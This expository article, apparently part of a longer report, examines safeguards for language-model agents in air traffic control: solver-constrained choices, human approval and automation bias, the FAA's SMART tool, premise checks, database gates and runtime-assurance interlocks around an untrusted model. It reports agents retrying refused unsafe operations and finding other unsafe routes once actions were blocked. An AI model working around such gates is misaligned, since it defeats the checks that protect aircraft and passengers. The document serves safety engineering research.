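Some transcripts make the task too easy. In one artificial scenario, a pilot reports a "near midair" before the transcript ends. Darrell and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a real recording, this time with flight tracks and a chart, and it correctly identified a breach of the right-of-way rules. But one pilot had already said on the radio that another aircraft was turning in front of him, and the other aircraft had moved away.

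Recognising such events is useful for reviewing flights afterwards, as Darrell and colleagues propose. A live warning would have to come before the pilots had described the problem. Darrell and colleagues also caution that their system may be too slow to run continuously on board, and that artificial scenarios from a single airport can't show how it would perform in service.

The wording of a warning can also give a model more authority than its designers intended. The model answer for one scenario contains instructions for one aircraft to "go around immediately" and for the other to continue landing or clear the runway. With no controller on the frequency, a pilot could easily take these as orders. A system that is only supposed to warn should describe the danger and leave the manoeuvre to the pilots, unless its developers can show that its instructions are safe.

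### Choosing among options that a solver has checked

*Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a more restricted use of a language model. The work, done at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), responds to research into staffing each en-route sector with one controller instead of the usual two. Workshops with controllers identified conflict resolution as a task that automation could help with.

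Existing solvers optimise a fixed formula, but controllers' preferences change with the situation. Berro and colleagues let controllers write their preferences as rules in ordinary language, and a language model applies those rules to the solver's output.

The documentation for DLR-KI's prototype, *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface*, describes five steps. The software detects a conflict in the BlueSky simulator and generates a list of possible solutions. The language model removes those that break the controller's filtering rules and sorts the rest by the sorting rules. The software then schedules the commands from the best solution.

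DLR tested the prototype with two sizes of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, on small artificial sets of rules and solutions. Berro and colleagues report that the models succeeded in most cases, but that the failures showed several limitations of language models. The tests measured only how well the models followed the rules, so they don't show how well a controller would manage a sector with the tool.

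The attraction of the design is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Let S be the set of solutions that the solver has checked. Filtering leaves a subset F, and sorting only changes the order of F, so:

chosen solution ∈ F ⊆ S

If every solution in S keeps all the aircraft separated, the model cannot create a new conflict by choosing among them, even if it chooses at random.

Letting the model choose among a solver's solutions works only if the surrounding software is built correctly. The solver must check each solution against all the traffic in the sector, not only the two aircraft in conflict. The model must return only an option's number, and the software must then send the solver's stored command for that option. If the model writes the command itself, it can change an altitude of 36,000 feet to 26,000, and the solver's guarantee no longer holds.

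The solver's check also expires. Suppose it finds three solutions for A and B, which are 40 miles apart and approaching head-on at 15 miles a minute:

| Solution | Separation if the manoeuvre starts at once | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| A turns right by 20 degrees | Nearly 7 miles | 45 seconds |
| A climbs 1,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute | 1,000 feet | 80 seconds |
| B descends 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute | 1,000 feet | 110 seconds |

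Because the aircraft fly at the same speed, the distance at which they pass is their separation when A starts its turn, multiplied by the sine of half the turn angle. This ignores the time A takes to turn. If A starts a 20° turn when they are 40 miles apart, the passing distance is 40 × sin 10°, or 6.9 miles.

Now suppose the controller's rules prefer turns to changes of level. The model correctly puts the turn first, but the controller is busy and approves it after 60 seconds. The aircraft are then 25 miles apart, so even with the turn they will pass 4.3 miles from each other at the same level, which is a loss of separation. The solver's calculation was right and the model followed the rules, but the approval came too late for the turn to keep the aircraft separated. The software therefore has to repeat the solver's check just before it sends the command.

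The model can also misread a preference. Usually this wastes fuel or annoys the controller. But a model that applies the filtering rules too strictly might reject all three solutions, and aircraft A and B would continue towards each other. The software needs a default for when the model rejects every solution, such as using the solver's first choice and alerting the controller.

Misreading a rule is much more serious if the rule protects against a hazard that the solver doesn't check for. For example, if a controller writes "keep aircraft out of the storm to the south" and the solver checks only the distance between aircraft, that instruction is the only thing keeping aircraft out of the storm. Such rules belong in the solver, where a misreading by the language model can't remove them.

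### Issuing clearances

A model that issues clearances itself is not limited to a list of safe options. In a sector with 20 aircraft, 40 possible levels and 72 possible headings (one every five degrees), it could give 2,240 different single instructions (20 × (40 + 72)), not counting speeds or combinations. Some of these would put aircraft on a collision course. The developers therefore have to show that the facts behind each clearance are true, that something outside the model will block an unsafe one, and that the clearance arrives in time and is compatible with the instructions given to other aircraft.

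Andriuškevičius and Sun gave their agent this authority in simulation, although they also suggest that language models could assist controllers. No public report up to early December 2026 describes a language model separating real aircraft. Researchers have begun to assess AI agents with human controllers' help, as in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), but passing such an assessment in simulation does not authorise an agent to control traffic.

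### Human approval as a safeguard

Many proposals avoid giving a model this much authority by requiring a controller to approve its suggestions. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, proposes such a design for a language-model assistant in simulated air traffic control. Depending on the severity of the situation, the time left and the system's confidence, the assistant can inform the controller, recommend an action, recommend it urgently, or prepare an action that the controller accepts with a single input. Hildebrandt rules out fully autonomous action because the controller is legally responsible for separation.

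The proposal is a design without test results. Its assistant asks for single-input approval in the most critical situations, when the controller has the least time to look for a mistake.

In the encounter between A and B, A's climb must start within 80 seconds. If the model's reply, the radio call and the pilots' response take 30 seconds, the controller has 50 seconds to decide. The controller can easily read "climb A to 36,000 feet" in that time, but reviewing it properly means checking that B is still level, that nobody else is using 36,000 feet and that A is able to climb, all while attending to other aircraft. These checks are most of the work of solving the conflict, so the assistant is little help to a controller unless they skip them, in which case their review adds little safety.

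In the Bay Area experiment, the expert gave full marks to an invented traffic report, which suggests that fluent wording makes it easier to skip the check. A controller may check a suggestion less carefully when it comes with a plausible reason.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Hildebrandt accepts that system design alone does not remove it, and cites research suggesting that an assistant that is not accurate enough can make its users perform worse than they would without it.

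A more accurate model may improve safety by less than it improves accuracy. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions a day, one of them wrong, and controllers catch nine in ten of the wrong ones. On average, a bad clearance gets through every ten days. If a better model made only one mistake every ten days, the same catch rate would let one through every 100 days. But controllers would see 9,999 good suggestions for every bad one, and they might well catch fewer than nine in ten of the bad ones.

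Controllers may also lose practice at separating aircraft, the job they are supposed to check. A controller who has spent a year mostly accepting the assistant's solutions has had few chances to work them out alone. If the assistant then fails in busy traffic, the controller must take over at once, perhaps with more aircraft than an unaided controller would normally handle.

Staffing plans can weaken the safeguard further. The single-controller sectors that motivated DLR's work would remove a colleague who might have noticed a bad suggestion. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the US FAA is thousands of certified controllers short and many controllers work mandatory overtime. The shortage makes automated help more attractive but also leaves the people who must check that help more tired.

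Direct evidence on how controllers use such advice is still thin. The JARVIS project, part of the European air traffic research programme SESAR, tested a digital assistant for resolving conflicts with eight controllers, each with a valid en-route licence and more than ten years' experience. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, they worked through simulated traffic over three days under three conditions:

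- a conventional tool that detected conflicts but gave no advice on resolving them
- the same tool with AI advice trained on the decisions of real controllers
- the same tool with advice based on expert judgement

If controllers in the trial do better with both kinds of advice than with none, advice itself is useful, and any further gain from the AI version would show the value of training on controllers' decisions. But SESAR considered it too early to give even provisional results. Nothing in Unmanned Airspace's account suggests that the assistant used a language model, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of fluent explanations.

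Good average performance in such a trial would not show that approval works as a safeguard. To show that, researchers would have to insert wrong suggestions without telling the controllers which ones were wrong, and count how many the controllers accepted. They would also need to repeat the test in heavy traffic and after months of use, since tired or habituated controllers may behave differently from volunteers trying out a new tool.

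### The FAA's SMART tool

The FAA's planning tool SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) has an advisory role in live operations. It uses about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest different routes or departure times. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive AI and machine learning, not generative AI. Its record is therefore not evidence about language models, but it shows how an aviation agency arranges human review of AI advice. FedScoop reports that SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

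Several people see each suggestion before it affects a flight. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

SMART began limited operations on 21 September 2026. Don Beyer, a congressman who had objected to the launch, later said a conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, 2 October 2026). Later in October, more than two dozen lawmakers called for a pause and asked how the FAA had tested the tool for safety and trained its staff.

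On 10 November the FAA instead extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Pope notes that the announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions. Davis reports that officials said they had tested the tool in phases, trained staff and carried out assessments before the expansion.

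Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to Bedford again on 24 November. They complained that the FAA had expanded SMART 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and asked what performance data justified the decision. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that Bedford replied at a hearing on 1 December that airlines and others had asked to try the tool on more routes. He said that it ran separately from the systems in towers and en-route centres, that controllers kept their authority over separation, and that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project. He did not name any benchmarks when asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand.

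Representative Rick Larsen told the hearing that these assurances were not enough, because aviation labour groups were saying the opposite. The controllers' union had said at the launch that it took no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART, and so could not judge how the system would affect its members' work.

Bedford's description of SMART as a planning tool is consistent with what is known about how it works. But planning affects separation indirectly, because a flight that avoids one congested sector adds to the traffic in another, where a controller must keep it apart from other aircraft. The critics therefore have good reason to ask for performance data even if SMART never issues a clearance. Useful data would include how often local managers reject its suggestions and why, and controllers' workload in the sectors that receive the diverted flights.

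## Premise checks on the facts an action relies on

It is safe for aircraft A to climb to 36,000 feet only if certain claims are true, such as that aircraft B is staying level at 35,000 feet. A premise is a claim like this about the present situation, which must be true for the proposed action to be right. An agent can reason correctly from a false premise.

Some premises were never true, such as the air pressure readings that models invented in the Bay Area test. Others were once true but are now out of date. A model can also have the correct, current value in its prompt and misread it, as when models dismissed a fire warning in the simulated Cessna.

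A more capable model may invent and misread less, but it can't account for changes that happen after the software builds its prompt. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program acts on a fact that has changed since the program checked it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines 66 realistic multi-step tasks for language-model agents. In 56 of them, an early step reads something, such as a calendar, that could change before a later step relies on it.

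### Checking the climb step by step

A premise check tests whether an action's premises are true and recent enough before the software carries it out. It has four steps:

1. List the premises of the proposed action.
2. Tie each premise to an authoritative source, such as an instrument or an official record, that overrides the model's own account.
3. Read that source and test both the value and its age.
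4. Admit the action, refuse it with a reason, or look again.

*StateMirror* (2026), which applies the idea to coding agents, has a compact notation for this. Let φ(a) be the set of facts that action a assumes, and let ψ(p, s) be a test of whether fact p holds in the present state s. The action passes only if

ψ(p, s) = true for every p in φ(a)

so a single false premise is enough to stop it.

Sometimes the test has no answer, for example because the radar missed an aircraft on its last sweep. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), software checks whether an action has taken effect and returns true, false or unknown. These checks only read data, so the software can safely repeat them after an "unknown". A premise check can also return "unknown" and be repeated, but each repeat leaves A less time to start its climb.

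For "A climb to 36,000 feet", the check might look like this:

| Premise | Source | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 feet is free | Radar tracks and the record of clearances | Refuses if another aircraft nearby is at that level, or has clearance to it or through it |
| B is staying at 35,000 feet | B's height over several radar updates, and B's clearance | Refuses if B's height is changing or B has clearance to another level |
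| A can climb 1,000 feet in a minute | A's pilots | Treats the answer as unknown until the pilots give it |
| The traffic picture is recent | The time stamp on the radar data | Fetches new data if the picture is too old, then repeats the other tests |

These tests cover only present facts. A separate interlock has to check geometrically whether A's future path stays clear of all the others.

Performance tables for A's type give an estimate of how fast it can climb, but the actual rate depends on its current weight, which its pilots know. Asking them takes an extra radio exchange. The software could instead send the clearance and rely on the pilots to say if they are unable to comply, but that only works if enough time remains for another solution.

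The age of the picture matters at these speeds. A and B close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so a picture 12 seconds old shows them 3 miles further apart than they are. If it shows 40 miles, the true distance is 37, so they will lose separation in 128 seconds instead of 140, and A must start its climb within 68 seconds instead of 80.

Software can correct this error by projecting both aircraft forward along their last known paths, but the projection misses any manoeuvre that began after the radar measurement. If B started climbing at 2,000 feet a minute just after that measurement, it has gained 400 feet in the 12 seconds, but the corrected picture still shows it level at 35,000 feet.

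### How long a fact stays good

Facts go out of date at different speeds, so a single age limit won't suit all of them. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) estimate how long an approval stays valid, using a value's distance from the point where the action becomes unacceptable and how fast the value has been changing.

time valid = margin ÷ recent rate of change

They also set a maximum, so that an approval can't last indefinitely just because a value happens to be steady.

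The rule works well for the distance between A and B. The climb takes 60 seconds, during which the aircraft close 15 miles, so they must be at least 20 miles apart when it starts. If they are 40 miles apart, the margin is 20 miles, which lasts 80 seconds at a closing speed of a quarter of a mile per second. Shraga and colleagues count an approval's age from the original observation, so an approval that arrives 12 seconds after the radar measurement has 68 seconds left.

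The rule was tested on five simulated computer systems, including a wireless network and a job scheduler. Without it, between 3.4 and 24.7 per cent of the actions that were acceptable when checked had become unacceptable eight simulation steps later. The rule reduced this range to between 0 and 1.8 per cent. On the wireless network, it did not reduce average performance, whereas a fixed age limit for every approval made performance clearly worse. An exact checker gave the approvals, so the results show the effect of delay but not of a language model's mistakes.

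The rule works badly for B's height. If B has been level for an hour, its recent rate of change is zero, so the rule allows the longest possible validity even just before B starts to climb. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can outpace their estimate. It is safer to divide the margin by the fastest physically possible rate of change. If the climb being checked is safe only while B stays within 200 feet of its measured height, and B can climb at 2,000 feet a minute, the measurement is valid for only six seconds.

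A radar that updates every 12 seconds could not meet that limit. The agent would need other evidence, or it could make the premise more dependable by telling B to maintain 35,000 feet before it tells A to climb.

### Gates that read the database first

Researchers have tested premise checks mostly on software tasks, such as customer service and file editing. No one has shown that the results carry over to live air traffic.

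*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles booking requests from a simulated customer. A written policy tells the agent which changes the airline allows, but the booking software accepts any correctly formatted command, even one the policy forbids. In 78 per cent of the failures with GPT-4o-mini, the database was left wrong without any error message. A radio would likewise transmit any clearance, even an unsafe one.

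Reddy and colleagues wrote four short programs called gates. Before the agent changes a booking, each gate reads the database and returns a decision:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The cancellation gate, for example, looks up the fare, the time of booking, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. Gates don't call a language model or change any data. When a gate rejects a command, it returns a reason to the agent.

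GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6 per cent of runs without the gates and 42.0 per cent with them. In a larger repeat of the experiment, the success rate rose almost as much, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent.

In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, because the gate checked the booking instead of relying on the customer's story. Without gates, agents handled it correctly in at most 1 of 16 runs.

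Most of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which rejected 161 commands, all of them wrong. The baggage gate rejected 42 commands, but 40 of those commands were right. Controllers would probably switch off a premise check that blocked 20 good clearances for every bad one.

Better models may still need such gates. GPT-5.2 triggered at least one rejection in 43 of 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with the gates. The experiment used five runs per task and was not repeated, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

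If a gate crashes, the software lets the command through, because Reddy and colleagues did not want faulty gates to block valid changes. This would be dangerous in air traffic control, where a check that crashes before a clearance should count as "unknown".

### The price of refusing when unsure

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measures how many useful actions a check blocks if it refuses every doubtful one. An action can succeed, fail cleanly or fail silently. In a clean failure, the software refuses the action or the action has no effect, and the agent can try again. A silent failure changes the wrong thing without an error message.

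In an experiment by Althoubi, software applied edits to program files whose lines had shifted or whose spacing had changed, as can happen after an agent reads a file. The software located each edit either by line number or by searching for text quoted in the edit. Althoubi's method, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best.

| How the software finds the place | Correct edits | Silent errors |
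|---|---|---|
| Line number | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Match that ignores spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Robust-Apply | 51% | 1 in 8,320 trials |

Approximate matching accepts nearly every edit, but its silent error rate rose to 39 per cent when an edit had several parts. Robust-Apply almost eliminates silent errors but rejects about half of the correct edits, which is a good trade if the agent has time to try again. The figure for Robust-Apply's silent errors covers a wider set of trials than the other figures.

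The same experiment suggests that an agent should propose a target altitude rather than a change in altitude. Like a line number, "climb 1,000 feet" depends on the current state. If another controller has already moved A to 36,000 feet, A will climb to 37,000. "Climb to 36,000 feet" avoids this. The proposal should also record the altitudes it relies on, such as "A at 35,000, B level at 35,000", so that the software can compare them with the radar.

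Althoubi also tested 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The full check caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but also flagged 10 per cent of valid ones. Two of its tests check whether the named program exists and whether the command follows the grammar. Both questions have exact answers, and these tests caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from a third test, which compared each command's options with an incomplete list taken from help pages.

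Althoubi therefore lets the exact tests block a command and uses the third only to warn. Separation software could similarly block a clearance to a callsign that isn't in the sector, but only warn about a doubtful estimate of A's climb rate.

The errors in both experiments were artificial. The checks also test only whether the computer can carry out an action as written, so a command that passes them can still do harm.

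### Weighing doubt against consequences

Checking every premise takes time, and some premises matter more than others. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it without checking for routine documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

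Their system, AMV-Guard, weighs the doubt about a premise against the loss from acting on it and the value of checking. In the simplest case there is one premise and one possible check:

- p is the probability that the premise is false
- θ is the loss if the agent acts and the premise is false
- κ is the cost of declining to act
- c is the cost of the check
- r is the probability that the check gives the right answer

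The expected losses are then:

act now: pθ

decline: κ

check first: c + π × min(p⁺θ, κ) + (1 − π) × min(p⁻θ, κ)

Here π is the probability that the check confirms the premise. The probability that the premise is false becomes p⁺ if the check confirms the premise and p⁻ if the check contradicts it. The agent takes whichever option has the smallest expected loss. This means it should check only if the result could change its decision and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the loss from checking.

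Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that B is no longer level, the check is right 90 per cent of the time, and the losses from declining and checking are 1 and 0.1. Then π is 0.82, p⁺ is about 0.012 and p⁻ is 0.5.

| Loss if the premise is false | Act now | Decline | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | Act |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | Check |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 1.1 | Decline |

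With a loss of 1,000, the check is useless because even if it confirms that B is level, a 1.2 per cent chance of error remains, and the expected loss from acting is about 12. A collision would be far worse than 1,000 on this scale, so only an extremely reliable check could justify a clearance.

However, refusing the climb does little harm only while A can still turn or B can still descend, and refusing every option ends in a collision. AMV-Guard uses a fixed penalty for declining, but a version for air traffic would have to raise that penalty as the other options expire.

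The full system handles several premises and adds two limits on risk. Let R be the expected loss from acting on the present evidence, and H the probability that the loss exceeds a tolerance δ. The expected loss from stopping now, V, is:

V = R if R ≤ min(δ, κ) and H ≤ ε; otherwise V = κ

value of check q = V now − (λC(q) + expected V after q)

C(q) is the cost of the check, and λ converts it into the same units as the losses. AMV-Guard runs the check with the highest positive value, updates its probabilities and repeats. When no check has a positive value, it acts if both limits hold and otherwise declines.

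AMV-Guard also looks two checks ahead. A's climb requires the target level to be free and B to be flying level. If both are in doubt, confirming one still leaves the climb too risky, so a program that looked only one check ahead would assign no value to either check and decline the climb. In development tests, looking two checks ahead raised the share of safe actions that AMV-Guard allowed from 17 to 100 per cent.

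Wang and colleagues tested the system on ToolSandbox, where agents send messages and change settings on a simulated device. They deliberately made many of the agents' stored facts false.

| Policy | Cases with a harmful action | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
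| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

Some runs still caused harm when everything was checked, because some checks were unreliable and this policy set no limit on the remaining risk. The harm figures leave out cases in which the agent misunderstood the task from the start. With those included, 7 per cent of AMV-Guard's runs caused harm.

On a second benchmark, AppWorld, a reduced version of AMV-Guard let a harmful action through in 7.9 per cent of cases, compared with 19.0 per cent without checks. Since the perfect score on the first benchmark was not repeated on another software benchmark, there is no reason to expect it with aircraft.

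The settings would also have to change. In the main test, ε was 0.05, which allows an action with an estimated one-in-twenty chance of serious loss. The software also gives every stored fact at least a 1 per cent initial chance of being wrong, although a busy sector would rely on thousands of facts a day that are much more dependable.

### Premises missing from the list

A check can only test the premises on its list. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) listed premises for 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting access. When a listed premise changed, the check prevented every unsafe operation. They also tested five hazards that the lists did not cover, such as deleting a file that another job had just begun to use, and the check missed all five in every trial.

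A blunter check, which blocks an action if the record has changed at all, stopped three of the five but also blocked 80 per cent of operations after harmless changes. It would be useless in air traffic control, because the traffic picture changes with every radar update and the check would block every action.

The list for A's climb also has gaps. It doesn't cover severe turbulence at 36,000 feet, or the possibility that A's pilots are already following a resolution advisory. Engineers can add these, but they can't be sure they have thought of everything.

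A language model could help list the premises an action relies on. Wang and colleagues compared a model against written rules that state what each tool requires. For familiar tools, the rules found every critical premise, while the model missed about one in 20. For unfamiliar tools, the rules found 12.6 per cent and the model found 95.9 per cent. Even when both were used together, harmful actions got through in 8.2 per cent of cases with unfamiliar tools and 15.2 per cent of cases in unfamiliar domains.

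Controllers use a fairly small set of instructions, so engineers can write the premises for each one in advance and use a model to suggest additions. Relying on the agent to list its own premises at run time is riskier, because the same mistake that leads it to propose a bad instruction can also lead it to omit the premise that would reveal the mistake. For example, an agent that assumes aircraft B is level may not list that assumption as a premise to check.

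The system shouldn't rely on the agent to report the age of its information either. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that relied on the model to state which version of a record it had read. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and 14.7 per cent of the decisions on its proposals ended in an unsafe change. When the software recorded the version itself, there were no unsafe changes. Separation software should keep its own record of which radar picture went into each prompt.

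### When the source or the rule is wrong

Suppose the tracking software attaches B's callsign to another aircraft's track. If the prompt and the premise check both use that track, they will agree and both be wrong. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. An independent source, such as B's pilots reporting their own altitude, may reveal the error.

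The rule behind a test can also be wrong, as the baggage gate shows, and writing rules with a language model makes this more likely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on controlling such agents, cites a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations kept the intended meaning. People therefore have to review each rule and test it on cases with known answers.

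### When a fact changes after the check

Zheng and colleagues also tried a check that read a record and approved the operation, which was then carried out as a separate step. When they forced a change between the two steps, this check was no better than having none, and 45.5 per cent of all operations were unsafe. They removed the problem by having the database test the conditions and carry out the operation in one indivisible step. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2 per cent of operations were unsafe with the two-step check, because the gap between the steps was so short.

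The gap for A's climb is far longer, because the radio call, the pilots' response and 60 seconds of climbing all come after the check. Software can reserve 36,000 feet so that no other controller or agent clears an aircraft into it, provided that they all use the same reservations, but it can't prevent B from changing course or height at any point during the gap.

The software therefore has to keep testing the premises until A is level at 36,000 feet, and it needs a prepared response for each stage. If B begins to climb when A is passing 35,500 feet, A needs a new instruction that works from its current position, because cancelling the original clearance won't help.

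### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal can also lead to another bad proposal. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that the record had changed, and showed them a possibly outdated copy, the agents retried the unsafe operation 48.2 per cent of the time. Showing them the current data reduced this to 26.6 per cent. Adding that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2 per cent, and naming the condition and giving its present value reduced it to 1.6 per cent. "Refused: B is climbing through 35,300 feet" is therefore a much better message than "Refused: data out of date".

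An agent that avoids repeating a mistake may still fail to find a good solution. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues consider this evidence weak because it comes from a single study.

The results are better for simulated household robots, which are closer to physical control than a booking system is. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that rejects impossible steps, such as taking a potato from a closed fridge, and reports which rule the step breaks. The planner then rewrites only the part of the plan that failed. It recovered from failures as reliably as planners that started again, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model.

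The robot has time to check its premise because the fridge doesn't move, but aircraft A and B get a quarter of a mile closer every second. Their software therefore needs a safe alternative ready before it rejects the climb.

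## Interlocks that block unsafe instructions

Premise checks cover only the present, but the danger in A's climb is a minute or two away. An interlock is a mechanism outside the model that predicts where the aircraft will be if the clearance goes out. It blocks the clearance if the predicted positions break a fixed safety limit, regardless of why the model proposed the clearance.

Blocking an unsafe instruction doesn't by itself separate converging aircraft, so engineers usually make the interlock part of a larger design called runtime assurance, which includes a safe action to take instead.

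### Runtime assurance

The design has four parts. An untrusted proposer, here the language model, suggests an action. A trusted monitor predicts the result, and a switching rule determines whether the action goes ahead. If it doesn't, a fallback controller takes over. This controller must be simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, an untested program might sort lists very quickly, and a short piece of code can check that its output is in order and that nothing is missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list, so the final result is correct whatever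 errors the fast program makes.

Aircraft are harder because a bad clearance moves the aircraft, so the fallback has to start from its new position and can't go back to the original list.

Interlocks are attractive for learned systems because engineers don't have to prove that the learned system itself is safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that conventional testing of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours. The paper analyzes a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. Runtime assurance guards against collision, a second monitor can switch off the whole experimental system, and a safety pilot is on board.

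Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three ways of intervening. Suppose that when A and B are 28 miles apart, the model proposes a 20-degree turn that would make them pass 4.9 miles from each other. A filtering design changes the proposal as little as possible, perhaps to 25 degrees. A switching design discards it, carries out a pre-planned manoeuvre and then returns control to the model. A latched design also carries out the pre-planned manoeuvre, but returns control only once some condition holds, such as A and B having passed each other.

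Filters can chatter, meaning they make rapid small corrections, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). An autopilot may handle this, but pilots can't follow a new heading by radio every few seconds. A latched design is probably the best of the three for voice control.

*Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs* (Harris, 2025) describes a small drone whose actions are proposed by a language model. While the model carried out a search, the runtime assurance module kept the drone out of restricted areas. In another scenario, the module predicted a conflict with a non-cooperative aircraft, steered the drone east and then let it finish its mission. Harris co-founded the company that makes the module and gives no failure rates, so the work demonstrates the architecture but provides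 little evidence of its reliability. The requirements he drew from the work are more useful, and include a language model that can handle a refusal, recovery actions proven to be effective, and a log of every intervention with its reason.

### The fallback must always have a way out

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule for a single time step. In words:

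action sent = proposed action, if the predicted next state is in S

action sent = fallback's action, otherwise

An interlock's protection depends on the choice of S, the set of states that count as safe. S should exclude states in which the aircraft are still separated but no action can keep them separated. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is exactly at the minimum safe distance from its leader and closing too fast to stop.

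S must therefore contain only states from which the fallback can keep every aircraft separated indefinitely. The aircraft start in S. The monitor passes a proposed action only if it leads to a state in S, and the fallback by definition keeps them in S. The aircraft therefore remain in S and stay separated, whatever the model proposes. This argument assumes that the predictions are accurate, that the fallback performs as verified and that no action bypasses the monitor.

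Nobody can list all the recoverable states of a busy sector in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a method that checks whether each state is recoverable as it arises. The monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state. Every point on the simulated path must respect the safety limits, and the path must end in a small set of states where the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely.

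That final set is easy to picture for a road vehicle, because a car can eventually stop. The fallback in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) keeps the car in its lane and slows it down. An airliner can't stop in flight, and even if it is level and alone at its altitude, it will meet other traffic sooner or later. The best available substitute is a state that stays safe long enough, say 15 minutes, for a controller to take over.

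### Allowing for position errors

Measured positions are never exact, so the monitor also has to allow for errors in them. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) derives a simple way to do this.

Let r be the true horizontal distance between two aircraft and r̂ the measured distance. Let e₁ and e₂ be the distances between each aircraft's true and measured positions. At worst, both errors make the aircraft look further apart than they are, so

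r ≥ r̂ − (e₁ + e₂)

Now suppose that the errors normally stay within bounds E₁ and E₂, and that the required minimum is R. The monitor enforces a larger minimum on the measured distance:

r̂ > R + E₁ + E₂

If both errors are within their bounds, then

r > R + E₁ + E₂ − (E₁ + E₂) = R

so the aircraft really are separated. True separation can fail only if at least one error exceeds its bound. If the probabilities of this are p₁ and p₂, the probability that the pair passes the test while actually being too close is at most p₁ + p₂. The result holds for errors of any distribution, even if the two aircraft's errors are related. The same reasoning works for height.

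The sum limits how often a pair is too close and still passes the check at a given moment, but not the share of passes that are wrong. If two aircraft are truly 4.9 miles apart, they can pass only if an error exceeds its bound, so every pass is a mistake.

Predicted positions need a further allowance because an aircraft may fly faster or slower than planned. In the evaluation by Tekaslan and colleagues, the aircraft with priority is expected to fly at 90 knots but may fly at 85 to 95. A prediction for 60 seconds ahead therefore covers every point the aircraft would reach between about 57 and 63 seconds at 90 knots, and the range widens for predictions further ahead.

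### Aircraft A, B and C

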